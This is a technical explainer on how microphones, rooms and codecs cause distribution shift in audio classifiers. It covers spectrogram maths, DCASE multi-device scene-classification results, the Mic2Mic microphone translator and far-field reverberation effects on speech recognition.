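# Distribution shift in audio models: how microphones, rooms and codecs degrade classifiers

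## What lies between a sound and the numbers a classifier receives?

An audio classifier is a computer model that assigns a label to a recording, such as the word someone spoke or the kind of place where the recording was made. It learns the numerical patterns that go with each label from labelled training recordings. In use, it receives recordings made with other microphones, rooms and software. These differences change the numbers even when the sounds and correct labels are the same, and accuracy often falls. A difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is called *distribution shift*.

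In audio, much of that difference comes from the *channel*, which is everything that alters a sound between its source and the model. The channel includes the room, the microphone, the device's processing and the *codec*, which compresses and restores audio, usually with some loss. Recordings made under the same conditions, such as on a single device, form a *domain*. A model is trained on data from the source domain and used in the target domain.

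### From a voice to a file

Suppose someone in a kitchen says "stop" to a phone two metres away. The direct sound reaches the phone after about six milliseconds. Weaker reflections from the walls, ceiling and worktop follow, and merge into a tail that dies away. A single click from the same spot would arrive as a sharp peak followed by the same pattern of reflections, and this whole pattern is the room's *impulse response*. The time the tail takes to decay by 60 decibels is the *reverberation time*, or RT60. The phone also picks up the hum of a refrigerator. The *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR) is the energy of the voice relative to the hum, in decibels.

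Inside the phone, a small membrane in the microphone capsule turns air pressure into voltage. Every capsule does this better at some frequencies than at others, and its *frequency response* describes how strongly it passes each one. Dirt and age change the response. *TELEVAL* (2025), a test suite for Chinese spoken-language models, lists clogged microphone ports and degraded hardware among the causes of missing high frequencies. An analogue-to-digital converter then measures the voltage thousands of times a second. At 16,000 measurements a second, it can represent frequencies up to 8,000 hertz. The converter also cuts off any peak that exceeds its voltage range, an error called *clipping*.

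*Mic2Mic* (Mathur, Isopoussu and colleagues, 2020) describes noise filtering and beamforming as software steps between the converter and the classifier, with settings that each manufacturer fixes. *Beamforming* combines several microphones with small relative delays, so that sound from one direction adds up and sound from elsewhere partly cancels. *Noise suppression* turns down the frequencies that seem to hold mostly noise at a given moment, and *gain control* raises quiet passages and lowers loud ones. A wrongly aimed beamformer also dulls the high frequencies, so it is rarely possible to tell from a recording alone whether weak treble comes from the microphone capsule or the software.

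Even one phone can have several channels. Android's documentation gives the example of a noise suppressor that targets steady noise and a gain control that expects a near speaker during calls, while during video recording they target wind and expect a distant speaker. For speech recognition, Android 12's *Audio Recording* rules require manufacturers to switch both functions off by default. They also recommend, but don't require, a roughly flat frequency response, within 3 decibels either way, so two phones that follow the recommendation can still differ by 6 decibels at some frequency.

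After that, an app may compress the audio with a codec, a network may lose pieces of it, and the receiving program converts it to the model's sampling rate. This conversion, called *resampling*, cannot restore what earlier steps removed. A file that once passed through a system with 8,000 samples a second contains nothing above 4,000 hertz, even if it is later converted to a higher rate.

### The chain as an equation

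With $s$ for the voice at its source and $x$ for the digital signal that arrives, the chain is

$$x = C\big(g\big(h_d * (h_r * s + n)\big)\big)$$

Here $h_r$ is the impulse response of the room, $n$ the background noise, $h_d$ the impulse response of the device, $g$ the non-linear processing (clipping, gain control, noise suppression) and $C$ the codec with any resampling. The star stands for *convolution*:

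$$(h * s)(t) = \sum_k h(k)\, s(t-k)$$

Each term of the sum is a copy of the source, delayed by $k$ samples and scaled by the impulse response at that delay. Convolving a dry recording (one with almost no room sound) with the impulse response of the kitchen or a microphone imitates the effect of that room or microphone.

Researchers simulate the steps of recording in different orders. *MicAugment* (Borsos, Li and colleagues, 2020), a method for imitating a device from a few seconds of its audio, combines the room and microphone into a single filter. It then weakens any frequency band whose power is below a threshold, adds filtered noise, and softly clips the peaks. *From Continuous to Discrete* (2025), on cleaning up degraded speech, adds noise before reverberation and ends with clipping, a reduced frequency range or lost packets. The recording simulation in *Mega-ASR* (2026), a speech recognition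 project, resamples the audio, adds noise, and then removes the lowest and highest frequencies.

The order of the linear parts matters little. Since $h_d * (u + n) = h_d * u + h_d * n$, moving the noise from one side of a filter to the other changes only the balance of frequencies within the noise. Order matters more with clipping, because clipping creates frequencies (harmonics) that were absent from the voice, and a filter removes some of them only if it comes after the clipping.

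The equation also keeps $h_r$ fixed, although in a real kitchen it changes whenever the speaker walks or turns, as Zhang, Geiger and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Learning for Environmentally Robust Speech Recognition*.

### From the waveform to a log-mel spectrogram

Audio classifiers usually take a *log-mel spectrogram* of $x$ as input, rather than $x$ itself. This is a grid of numbers with time along one side and frequency bands along the other. *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes the standard calculation in three steps.

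The first is the short-time Fourier transform. It cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows, or frames, and works out how much of each frequency a window contains:

$$X[k,t] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x[n + tR]\, w[n]\, e^{-2\pi i k n/N}$$

$N$ is the window length in samples, $R$ the step from one window to the next, $k$ the frequency bin and $t$ the frame. In this formula, $n$ is the sample index. The weights $w$ taper towards both ends of the window because an abrupt cut would spread energy into neighbouring frequencies. The squared magnitude $|X[k,t]|^2$ is the power.

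Next, a set of overlapping triangular filters gathers the bins into bands. Their centres lie at equal distances on the mel scale, which approximates the way listeners judge pitch:

$$m = 2595 \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right)$$

On the mel scale, the step from 1,000 to 2,000 hertz covers 521 mels, while the step from 7,000 to 8,000 hertz covers only 138. The bands therefore get wider as frequency rises.

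The last step takes the logarithm of the energy in each band $b$, with a small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents a logarithm of zero:

$$S[b,t] = \log\left(\sum_k B_b[k]\,|X[k,t]|^2 + \epsilon\right)$$

where $B_b$ is the filter of that band. Developers choose the settings to suit the sounds. The audio model in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) takes speech at 16,000 samples a second, with windows of 25 milliseconds, steps of 10 milliseconds and 128 bands, which comes to 12,800 numbers for each second of sound. *MetaPerch* (2026), a model for animal sounds, also uses 128 bands but samples at 32,000 and covers 60 hertz to 16 kilohertz. The speech setting would discard the upper half of that range.

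### Why a fixed filter becomes a constant offset

A microphone with a short, unchanging impulse response multiplies each frequency by the same factor in every frame. Kośmider (2021), in *Spectrum Correction*, a method for matching recordings from different devices, writes the recorded amplitude as the original amplitude times the device's response $H_d(f)$, with the response of the surroundings as a further multiplier. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

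$$\log|X[k,t]|^2 \approx \log|S_0[k,t]|^2 + \log|H_d[k]|^2$$

where $S_0$ is the spectrum of the sound that reaches the microphone. The last term contains no $t$. It is the same in every frame, and *Spectral Denoising for Microphone Classification* (2022) relies on this to estimate a microphone's response from ordinary speech.

If a microphone halves the amplitude throughout one band, the power in that band falls to a quarter, a change of $10\log_{10}(1/4)$, or about −6 decibels. The change is the same in every frame, whatever sound the frame contains. The band's values in the grid fall by about 1.39 if they are natural logarithms of power, and by half as much if they are natural logarithms of amplitude. The band's rises and falls over time do not change, and in principle subtracting a single constant from its values removes the difference.

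Kośmider calls the model naïve because it leaves out non-linear and phase distortions, though it works well in practice. It also holds only under some conditions. For example, Khademian and Homayounpour (2015), in *Modeling State-Conditional Observation Distribution using Weighted Stereo Samples*, note that the sum carries over to mel bands only if the response is flat within each band. Otherwise, the offset depends on the sound. If a microphone halves the amplitude in the upper half of a band and leaves the lower half unchanged, a sound with all its energy in the lower half loses nothing, one with all its energy in the upper half loses 6 decibels, and one that fills the band evenly loses about 2.

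Noise that enters after the filter, such as hiss from the phone's electronics, also makes the microphone's offset vary with the loudness of the voice. Suppose the hiss adds 1 unit of energy to a band. In a loud frame with 100 units of voice, the same microphone, which cuts the voice's energy to a quarter, lowers the total from 101 to 26, a drop of 5.9 decibels. In a quiet frame with 1 unit of voice, the total falls from 2 to 1.25, a drop of 2 decibels. (These sums ignore the phase between voice and hiss, which adds a random term.) Noise from the kitchen passes through the microphone along with the voice, so it doesn't change the microphone's offset.

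Room responses are usually too long for the rule to hold. Zhang and colleagues put typical reverberation times in homes and offices at 200 to 1,000 milliseconds, while the windows last only a few tens of milliseconds. With a one-second response and a frame every 10 milliseconds, each sound smears over the next 100 frames. Gain control and noise suppression also break the rule, because their effect changes with the signal from moment to moment.

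### What can change between training and use

Statisticians describe a domain as a joint probability distribution over inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses this set-up, with one distribution for the source domain and another for the target. A distribution shift is any difference between the two. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) separates three cases:

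- In *covariate shift* the inputs change, but the probability of each label for a given input, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same.
- In *label shift* the class frequencies $P(Y)$ change, while each class still produces the same kinds of input.
- In *concept shift* the relation of input to label changes, for instance because people redefine a category.

Some such assumption is unavoidable, because if all the labels swapped while the inputs stayed the same, no amount of unlabelled target data would reveal the change.

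A new microphone only partly fits the definition of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relationship between input and label does not. If the new microphone weakens the high frequencies, an "s" may produce the numbers that an "f" produced on the old one. The same numbers then need a different label, even though the definition of an "s" hasn't changed. Writers on medical imaging, where a new scanner poses the same problem, often classify it as covariate shift, as *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) does.

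*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) avoids the difficulty by adding a third quantity, the physical reality $Z$ behind the image. In audio, $Z$ is the sound before the channel alters it. A change of device is then an *acquisition shift*, which changes $P(X \mid Z)$, the way a given sound becomes a recording, but not the sounds or their labels. A new site can change those too.

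| What changes | Name in Castro and colleagues | New microphone only | New site |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a given sound becomes a recording | Acquisition shift | Yes | Yes, through the room |
| How often each class occurs | Prevalence shift | No | Often |
| How a class sounds at its source | Manifestation shift | No | Possibly, e.g. different trains in a metro station |
| How people label a given recording | Annotation shift | No | Possibly, if other people do the labelling |

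The distinction matters because the symptoms can look alike but the remedies differ. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) makes this point about scanners and disease rates. A change in either can move a model's outputs in a similar way, but recalibrating the outputs helps with changed disease rates and assumes that nothing else has shifted. Similarly, if a city's noise monitors report more traffic after an upgrade, there may be more cars, or the new microphones may pass more of the low rumble.

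### Tasks and metrics

Much of the research on recording conditions concerns four tasks. *Acoustic scene classification* assigns a recording to a type of place, such as a park or a metro station. Unusually, the channel can help with this task, because a station's echo helps to identify it. Kośmider therefore wants to remove the device's response and keep that of the surroundings. *Speech recognition* turns spoken words into written ones (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). *Speaker verification* checks from a voice whether the speaker is who they claim to be. *Fake-speech detection* separates live human speech from synthetic, converted or replayed speech.

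The usual metric for scene classification is *accuracy*, the share of recordings that receive the right label. Accuracy depends on class frequencies, so if 80% of the recordings come from streets, a model that labels every recording "street" scores 80%.

Speech recognition has the *word error rate* (WER):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{number of words spoken}}$$

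If a system transcribes "turn off the kitchen light" as "turn of the chicken light", two of the five words are wrong and the word error rate (WER) is 40%. WER can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of extra words. Transcribing "stop" as "It's a top" produces one substitution and two insertions against a single spoken word, which is a WER of 300%.

Speaker verification and fake-speech detection systems produce a score and accept or reject the speech by comparing that score with a threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more genuine speech but accepts fewer impostors or fakes. The *equal error rate* (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally frequent, so a system that accepts 5% of impostors and rejects 5% of genuine speakers at the same threshold has an EER of 5%. Guessing gives 50%. Evaluators find this threshold from the test scores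 themselves, so the EER may not reflect a shift in scores caused by a new channel. For example, if a microphone lowers every score by the same amount, the EER stays the same, but a bank that fixed its threshold beforehand will reject more of its genuine customers.

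## How much accuracy is lost when only the microphone changes?

To isolate the microphone's effect on accuracy, researchers must record the same sound on each device at the same moment. If someone says "stop" to one phone today and to another tomorrow, the voice, the distance and the background noise change along with the microphone, so a difference in accuracy could come from any of them. Some researchers carry several devices through real places, while others replay recorded speech to several microphones at once.

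### Four devices on one person

Much of the evidence on scene classification comes from the TAU Urban Acoustic Scenes Mobile data. Researchers at Tampere University recorded it for DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events), a series of research challenges. Mesaros, Heittola and Virtanen (2018), in *A multi-device dataset for urban acoustic scene classification*, describe the original recordings, from six European cities. Whoever made a recording carried four devices that ran at the same time:

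| Device | Equipment | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A | Soundman in-ear microphones with a Zoom F8 recorder | In the ears |
| B | Samsung Galaxy S7 phone | In the hand, at torso height |
| C | iPhone SE | In a sleeve on one backpack strap |
| D | GoPro Hero5 Session camera | On the other backpack strap |

Device A is a high-quality *binaural* recorder, which records one channel at each ear. The ten scenes are an airport, a shopping mall, a metro station, a pedestrian street, a public square, a street with traffic, a park, and rides in a tram, a bus and a metro train. Software aligned the four recordings in time, and the researchers cut them into ten-second segments. By 2020 the data covered twelve cities, according to *Acoustic scene classification*, the task page for that year's DCASE challenge.

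Even these recordings don't completely isolate the microphone's effect, because the devices sat in different places on the body. The head blocks some of the sound reaching each ear, for example, and a coat can muffle a phone on a backpack strap.

In 2018, Mesaros and colleagues trained a small convolutional network (a neural network that looks for local patterns in the spectrogram) only on recordings from device A, with no correction for other devices. It reached 63.6% accuracy on new recordings from device A, an average of 47.6% on the two phones, and 27.5% on the GoPro. Guessing would give 10%. The researchers suspect that the GoPro's audio compression caused its much larger loss, so that result may reflect the codec as much as the microphone.

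The effect of changing the device varied widely between scenes, which the averages don't show. The network recognised 82.9% of the park recordings from device A but only 6.9% of those from the GoPro, and it recognised none of the GoPro's recordings of pedestrian streets. On shopping malls, however, it did better with the GoPro (78.5%) than with device A (62.2%). This pattern suggests that the GoPro's sound tended to make the network give the same few labels to many kinds of scene. An estimate of how much time people spend in parks, based on recordings from such a camera, would have been close to zero.

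### How microphones differ, and what a simulation reproduces

Frequency response is the easiest difference between microphones to describe, because a fixed response shifts each band of the log-mel spectrogram by a roughly constant amount. Other differences have more complicated effects.

*Self-noise* is the hiss that a microphone and its electronics produce even in silence. It matters most in quiet scenes. If a quiet moment in a park measures 30 decibels and the microphone's self-noise is also equivalent to 30, the recorded level is 33 decibels. The same self-noise has almost no effect on the recorded level of a tram passing at 80 decibels.

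Gain control can remove a useful clue by bringing recordings of a busy street and a quieter park closer in level. Clipping starts at a sound level that depends on the device's gain and converter, so the same tram may sound clean on one phone and distorted on another.

Beamforming makes the frequency response depend on direction. Take a device that simply adds the signals of two microphones 5 centimetres apart. A voice straight ahead reaches both at once, and the signals reinforce each other. A voice from the side, along the line that joins the microphones, reaches one of them about 0.15 milliseconds after the other. The two signals cancel at the frequency for which this delay is half a cycle:

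$$f = \frac{c}{2d} = \frac{343}{2 \times 0.05} = 3430\ \text{hertz}$$

where $c$ is the speed of sound in metres per second and $d$ the distance between the microphones. If the speaker walks from the front of the device to its side, the direct sound loses that frequency, although nothing about the device has changed.

Carrying dozens of recording devices through a city is impractical, so the DCASE organisers simulated additional ones. *Acoustic scene classification in DCASE 2020 Challenge* (2020) describes how they convolved audio from device A with an impulse response they had measured on another mobile device. They then applied *dynamic range compression*, which narrows the gap between loud and quiet passages, with settings specific to each simulated device. They had measured the impulse responses from several angles, and chose one angle at random for each location.

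| Difference between devices | In the simulated devices? |
|---|---|
| Frequency response | Yes, through the impulse response |
| Gain control | Partly, through dynamic range compression |
| Self-noise | No, the audio keeps device A's noise |
| Clipping | No separate step for it |
| Beamforming | At most its fixed effect for one direction |
| Noise suppression and codec | No |

The simulated devices isolate the effect of the device better than the real ones, because their audio is always recorded at the ears of the person recording and the position on the body stays the same. Other researchers cannot repeat the simulation exactly, however, because the impulse responses are proprietary and DCASE does not publish them.

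### The 2020 challenge, device by device

The 2020 challenge was for systems that work on many devices. The training recordings came from six *seen* devices: A, B, C and the simulated devices S1 to S3. The organisers tested the systems on these six and on five *unseen* devices that supplied no training recordings: the GoPro and the simulated devices S7 to S10. In the official split, device A supplied 10,215 of the 13,965 training segments, and each of the other seen devices supplied only 750.

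The best of 92 systems reached 76.5% accuracy, against 51.4% for the organisers' baseline, which had no means of dealing with a change of device. The results that DCASE published for each device show where the difference arose (the figures for groups of simulated devices are averages of the published values):

| Device | Seen in training? | Baseline | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, binaural recorder | Yes | 72.8% | 81.1% |
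| B, Galaxy S7 | Yes | 61.7% | 75.6% |
| C, iPhone SE | Yes | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| S1–S3, simulated | Yes | 58.5% | 77.3% |
| S7–S10, simulated | No | 40.8% | 76.9% |
| D, GoPro | No | 22.8% | 65.6% |

The best system beat the baseline by 8 points on device A, 36 on the unseen simulated devices and 43 on the GoPro. A classifier that was better overall would have gained more on device A, so most of the improvement must have come from handling unfamiliar devices better. The organisers attribute much of the improvement to *data augmentation*, or training on altered copies of the recordings. Only a few teams used methods that explicitly adapt a model to another device.

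A new device also affected the baseline's accuracy far more than a new city did. Accuracy fell from 63.1% on devices in the training data to 37.2% on unseen devices, but it was nearly the same in cities from the training data (51.5%) and new cities (51.8%).

The best system had almost closed the gap between seen and unseen simulated devices, to less than half a point, but it scored more than 11 points lower on the GoPro than on the unseen simulated ones. The GoPro was mounted on a backpack strap and compressed its audio. The simulation imitates neither condition, so we can't tell from this result which differences caused the drop. Still, doing well on simulated devices doesn't guarantee doing well on a real one. A high overall score doesn't guarantee it either, since two systems with 73.6% and 73.4% overall scored 52.9% and 65.0% on the GoPro.

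This matters for more recent work because researchers still use the same recordings. In *An Entropy-Guided Curriculum Learning Strategy for Data-Efficient Acoustic Scene Classification* (2025), the test recordings come from a later edition with one-second clips, and the three unseen devices, S4 to S6, are all simulated. Accuracy on such a test may therefore overstate how well a system works on a new physical device. *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) also uses device A as the source domain and other devices as targets to test ways of adapting a model.

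### Does a larger network lose less?

The 2020 systems had at least some training data from six devices. In *Over-Parameterization and Generalization in Audio Classification*, Koutini, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on device A alone, then tested them on device A and on the other devices in the development data. For each scene, the test recordings came from cities that had contributed no training examples of that scene. The change of city therefore affected both results, and the gap between them came from the device.

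Researchers varied the width of a network, which is the number of patterns each layer can detect. Their narrowest network, with a base width of 32, already classified 99.99% of its training recordings correctly, but widening it to 512 raised accuracy on unseen devices by about 10%. On device A, widths above 128 made little difference. A developer who tested only on device A would have had little reason to choose the widest network, although it was the better choice for a phone.

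Adding layers did not help in the same way, and often reduced accuracy. Koutini and colleagues attribute the loss to a larger *receptive field*, the area of the spectrogram that each output depends on, which usually grows as a network gets deeper. A version of the network that gave less weight to distant frequencies did better at every width. One plausible reason is that a network can't learn a microphone's response as easily from a narrow band, because the response is a pattern across the whole frequency range.

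A wider network also has more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To separate the effect of width from that of parameter count, the researchers removed connections until each wide network had as many parameters as the one with width 64. When they removed connections at random before training, moderate widening still helped, but the gain faded in the widest networks. When they gradually removed the connections with the smallest weights during training, even the network with width 512 lost little accuracy on unseen devices after losing 98.4% of its connections. So the number of parameters alone does not explain why wider networks perform better with a new microphone.

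### The same speech on three microphones

In *Mic2Mic*, Mathur and colleagues measured how changing the microphone affects speech recognition. They re-recorded the clean test set of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English speech, on three inexpensive microphones at once, with no background noise. The set contains 5.4 hours of speech from 40 people. They then transcribed every version with DeepSpeech2, a recogniser trained without any recordings from these microphones.

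| Recording | Type of microphone | Price | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original files | Not re-recorded | | 6.5% |
| ReSpeaker | Seven microphones with beamforming | $80 | 23.5% |
| PlugUSB | Single USB microphone | $5 | 26.1% |
| Matrix Voice | Seven microphones with beamforming | $55 | 41.1% |

The microphones account for only part of the rise from 6.5%, because the re-recorded speech, unlike the original files, had also passed through a loudspeaker and the air. That affected all three recordings in much the same way, so the spread from 23.5% to 41.1% is a better measure of the microphone's effect. The Matrix Voice led to about 176 more errors per thousand words than the ReSpeaker.

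The spread in error rates still reflects both the microphone capsules and the software used with them, and either could explain why recordings from the Matrix Voice had little energy at high frequencies. Price did not predict accuracy in this small test, since the $5 microphone led to far fewer errors than the $55 one.

A high-quality reference microphone would help to separate the effects of the playback from those of the device. *Influence of recording instrumentation on measurements of voice in sentence contexts* (2025) used one alongside phones and tablets to record sentences by people with typical and disordered voices, played through a head-and-torso model. The reference recording contains the same playback with much less colouring from the device. The study concerns acoustic measurements of the voice, so it gives no error rates for a recogniser.

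DeepSpeech2 is an old system, so its error rates are a poor guide to how many mistakes a newer one would make. *MUSCAT* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual scientific conversations, uses Whisper, a more recent recogniser from OpenAI, to compare recordings from several devices. When English speakers wore Aria glasses, which have built-in microphones, the glasses gave the lowest word error rate, up to 29% better than a device labelled OWL. When the speakers weren't wearing them, the glasses did worse than the OWL. The choice of device therefore still affects a newer recogniser, but because the results also depend on where the microphones are, the comparison doesn't provide an up-to-date figure for the microphone alone.

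### Translating one microphone into another

Mathur and colleagues also proposed a remedy called Mic2Mic, a neural network that alters each spectrogram from a new microphone before it reaches the existing model. The altered spectrogram resembles one from the microphone that supplied the training data. The model doesn't change, which is useful when a developer has no access to its parameters.

Mathur and colleagues trained the translator with a *CycleGAN*, a method that learns to translate between two collections of examples without matching pairs. It needs recordings from both microphones, but they can contain different words and need no labels. Training on the same speech recorded on both microphones would require users to repeat set phrases and someone to align the recordings.

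The method trains several networks together. A translator $G$ turns spectrograms from the new microphone into imitations of the training microphone. A discriminator $D$ learns to give genuine spectrograms from the training microphone a score of 1 and imitations a score of 0. The translator tries to make its imitations score 1, by reducing

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new}}\big[(D(G(x)) - 1)^2\big]$$

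where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the spectrograms $x$ from the new microphone. With this goal alone, $G$ could turn "stop" into a convincing recording of "go". A second translator $F$, which works in the opposite direction with its own discriminator, prevents this. Translating a spectrogram with $G$ and back with $F$ should restore the original:

$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new}}\big[\lVert F(G(x)) - x \rVert_1\big]$$

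The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. Finally, $G$ should leave a spectrogram $y$ alone if it already comes from the training microphone:

$$L_{\text{identity}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{training}}\big[\lVert G(y) - y \rVert_1\big]$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of these terms. Afterwards only $G$ is necessary, and the developer can discard the other networks.

Mathur and colleagues tested the translator on two simpler tasks, recognising one of twelve spoken keywords and an actor's emotion. They did not test its effect on DeepSpeech2's word error rate. They replayed the recordings through a studio loudspeaker in a quiet room, with each microphone 12 centimetres away. For the comparison, they trained the translator on 15 minutes of speech from each microphone, using words that did not occur in the keyword test.

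They express the result as the share of lost accuracy that the translator recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{a_{\text{translated}} - a_{\text{new}}}{a_{\text{same}} - a_{\text{new}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{same}}$ is the accuracy on the training microphone, $a_{\text{new}}$ the accuracy on the new one, and $a_{\text{translated}}$ the accuracy on the new one after translation. For keywords, the figures were:

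| Training microphone | New microphone | Same microphone | New, untranslated | New, translated | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix Voice | ReSpeaker | 78.8% | 66.4% | 75.5% | 73% |
| Matrix Voice | PlugUSB | 78.8% | 72.1% | 77.9% | 87% |
| ReSpeaker | Matrix Voice | 81.0% | 66.5% | 78.9% | 86% |
| ReSpeaker | PlugUSB | 81.0% | 73.2% | 79.0% | 74% |
| PlugUSB | Matrix Voice | 82.3% | 75.8% | 80.3% | 69% |
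| PlugUSB | ReSpeaker | 82.3% | 76.1% | 80.2% | 66% |

Changing the microphone lowered accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points in one task and by 4 to 9 in emotion recognition. Across both tasks, the translator recovered 66% to 89% of the lost accuracy.

The share of lost accuracy that the translator recovers depends on the baseline. A keyword model trained on recordings from the Matrix Voice reaches 77.9% accuracy on the PlugUSB after translation, while one trained on PlugUSB recordings reaches 82.3%. Measured against 82.3%, the translator recovers 57% of the loss instead of 87%. The 57% figure is more relevant to a developer who could collect labelled recordings from the new microphone.

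Mathur and colleagues also tried simpler corrections. They measured each microphone's frequency response with a tone that swept through the frequencies, and used the ratio of two responses to correct the recordings. The translator did better than this correction, which should have removed most of the loss if the microphones had differed only in a fixed response. Gain control and noise suppression may explain the difference, since they change with the signal and may respond differently to a sweeping tone than to speech. The translator also did better than general-purpose noise reduction, and about as well as a version trained on matching pairs.

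The translator still helped when a model was trained on more than one microphone. A keyword model trained on recordings from both the Matrix Voice and the PlugUSB lost 10 points of accuracy on the ReSpeaker, and translation recovered nearly 70% of that loss.

The method was practical on the phones of its time. Its benefit levelled off with less than 20 minutes of recordings, and translating five seconds of audio took 112 milliseconds on a 2017 phone processor and 750 milliseconds on a 2014 one. But each pair of microphones needs its own translator, so a company that supports fifty phone models would have to train and maintain about fifty of them. The quiet room also made translation easier. In a real kitchen, recordings from a new phone would also contain refrigerator noise and echo, which the translator could not directly separate from the microphone's effects.

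## Why do rooms and distance make speech harder to recognise?

In the *Mic2Mic* tests, each microphone stood 12 centimetres from a loudspeaker in a quiet room, but people often talk to smart speakers and meeting-room microphones from several metres away. Engineers call this *far-field* recording. It makes speech harder to recognise because the voice is weaker when it arrives, the room's reflections smear it over time, and the microphone also picks up other sounds, such as a television (Haeb-Umbach, Heymann and colleagues, 2020, *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition*).

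### Direct sound, early reflections and the late tail

When someone in a kitchen speaks to a phone two metres away, the *direct sound* reaches the phone first. *Early reflections*, which have bounced off one or a few surfaces, follow so soon that they mostly reinforce the voice. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues note that early reflections help both human listeners and speech recognisers.

After about 50 milliseconds, the sound has travelled 17 metres and hit the kitchen's surfaces several times. The reflections then arrive too close together for anyone to tell them apart, as *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) describes. They form the *late tail*, which makes speech harder to understand and greatly reduces recognisers' accuracy.

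RT60 measures how quickly a room's reverberation fades, but not how loud the reverberation is compared with the direct sound. It is much the same whether someone holds the phone to their mouth or calls to it from across the room, although the two recordings sound very different.

### Why distance lowers the direct-to-reverberant ratio

The *direct-to-reverberant ratio* (DRR) captures that difference. It compares the energy of the direct sound with the energy of all the reflections:

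$$\text{DRR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_{k \le k_0} h_r(k)^2}{\sum_{k > k_0} h_r(k)^2}$$

where $h_r$ is the room's impulse response and $k_0$ is a point just after the direct sound has arrived.

Direct sound spreads out as it travels, and loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. The reflections have crossed the room many times, so they are about equally loud everywhere in it. Stepping back from the microphone therefore weakens the direct sound but hardly changes the reverberation. The two are equal at the *critical distance* $d_c$. For a source that radiates equally in all directions, a common approximation is

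$$d_c \approx 0.057 \sqrt{\frac{V}{\text{RT60}}}, \qquad \text{DRR} \approx 20 \log_{10} \frac{d_c}{d}$$

with the room's volume $V$ in cubic metres, RT60 in seconds, and the distance $d$ between speaker and microphone in metres.

In a kitchen of 30 cubic metres with an RT60 of 0.6 seconds, the critical distance is only about 40 centimetres. If the phone is 10 centimetres from the speaker's mouth, the direct sound is 12 decibels stronger than the reverberation. At two metres, it is 14 decibels weaker. (A voice is louder towards the front, so the ratio is somewhat better when the speaker faces the phone.)

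Distance also lowers the SNR, because the voice gets quieter at the microphone while background noise, such as a refrigerator's hum, stays the same. When the speaker moves from 10 centimetres to two metres away, the direct sound falls by 26 decibels, but the total energy of the voice, including its reflections, falls by only about 12. An SNR that counts reflections as part of the voice therefore also falls by about 12 decibels, and does not show that most of the remaining voice energy is reverberation.

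### Why reverberation is not a constant offset

Unlike a microphone's short, fixed response, reverberation doesn't add a constant to each band of the log-mel spectrogram, because the tail far outlasts the analysis window of about 25 milliseconds. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues express the result as a convolution over frames:

$$X[k,t] \approx \sum_{\tau=0}^{L-1} H_r[k,\tau]\, V[k,t-\tau] + N[k,t]$$

Here $V$ and $N$ are the spectra of the dry voice and the noise, and $H_r[k,\tau]$ describes how much of frequency $k$ the room still returns after $\tau$ frames. With a short filter, only the term for $\tau = 0$ matters. In the kitchen, with a frame every 10 milliseconds, the sum covers about 60 frames, so each frame also contains energy from earlier ones.

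Reverberation from a loud vowel can mask a quiet consonant that follows it. In a room with an RT60 of 0.6 seconds, the reverberant tail falls by 10 decibels every 100 milliseconds. If the vowel is 20 decibels louder than the consonant, its tail can stay above the consonant for about 200 milliseconds, which is longer than many consonants last.

Suppose the vowel has 100 units of energy in some band and the consonant has 1. If the consonant comes 100 milliseconds after the vowel ends, the vowel's reverberant tail still contributes 10 units, so the frame contains 11 units and the measured level is 10.4 decibels too high. If the same consonant follows a long pause, the frame contains 1 unit and the measurement is correct. The room and the consonant are the same in both cases, but the error depends on what the speaker said before, so no single constant can correct both frames.

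For simplicity, this calculation assumes that the vowel stops abruptly, that its tail starts at the vowel's own level, and that the tail fades at the same rate in every band. With the phone 10 centimetres from the mouth, the tail would start about 12 decibels lower and cover the consonant for about 80 milliseconds instead of 200. An "s" has most of its energy at high frequencies, where many vowels have little, so a vowel's tail covers an "s" less than it covers an "m".

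Reverberation also fills silences. When someone says "stop", their lips close just before the "p" is heard, leaving a brief silence. In a reverberant kitchen, echoes of the "o" fill this gap, so a recogniser loses one of the cues for the "p".

Early reflections distort the spectrogram less than later ones. Haeb-Umbach and colleagues treat the direct sound and early reflections together as one fixed factor for each frequency, although this ignores some smearing between frames. In principle, a much longer window would allow the whole room response to be treated the same way, but a window longer than half a second would blend several speech sounds into one frame.

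### What tests in real rooms have found

Organised challenges have measured far-field recognition for more than a decade. For the REVERB challenge, people read newspaper sentences two to three metres from the microphones. According to Haeb-Umbach and colleagues, the 2014 baseline had a WER of 49% with one microphone. Better neural networks reduced this to 22.2%, and adding several microphones and *dereverberation*, which removes part of the late tail, reduced it to 6.14%. The CHiME challenges (Computational Hearing in Multisource Environments) moved on to harder recordings, such as casual talk at dinner parties, where the WER fell from almost 80% for the CHiME-5 baseline in 2018 to 30.5% in CHiME-6 in 2020.

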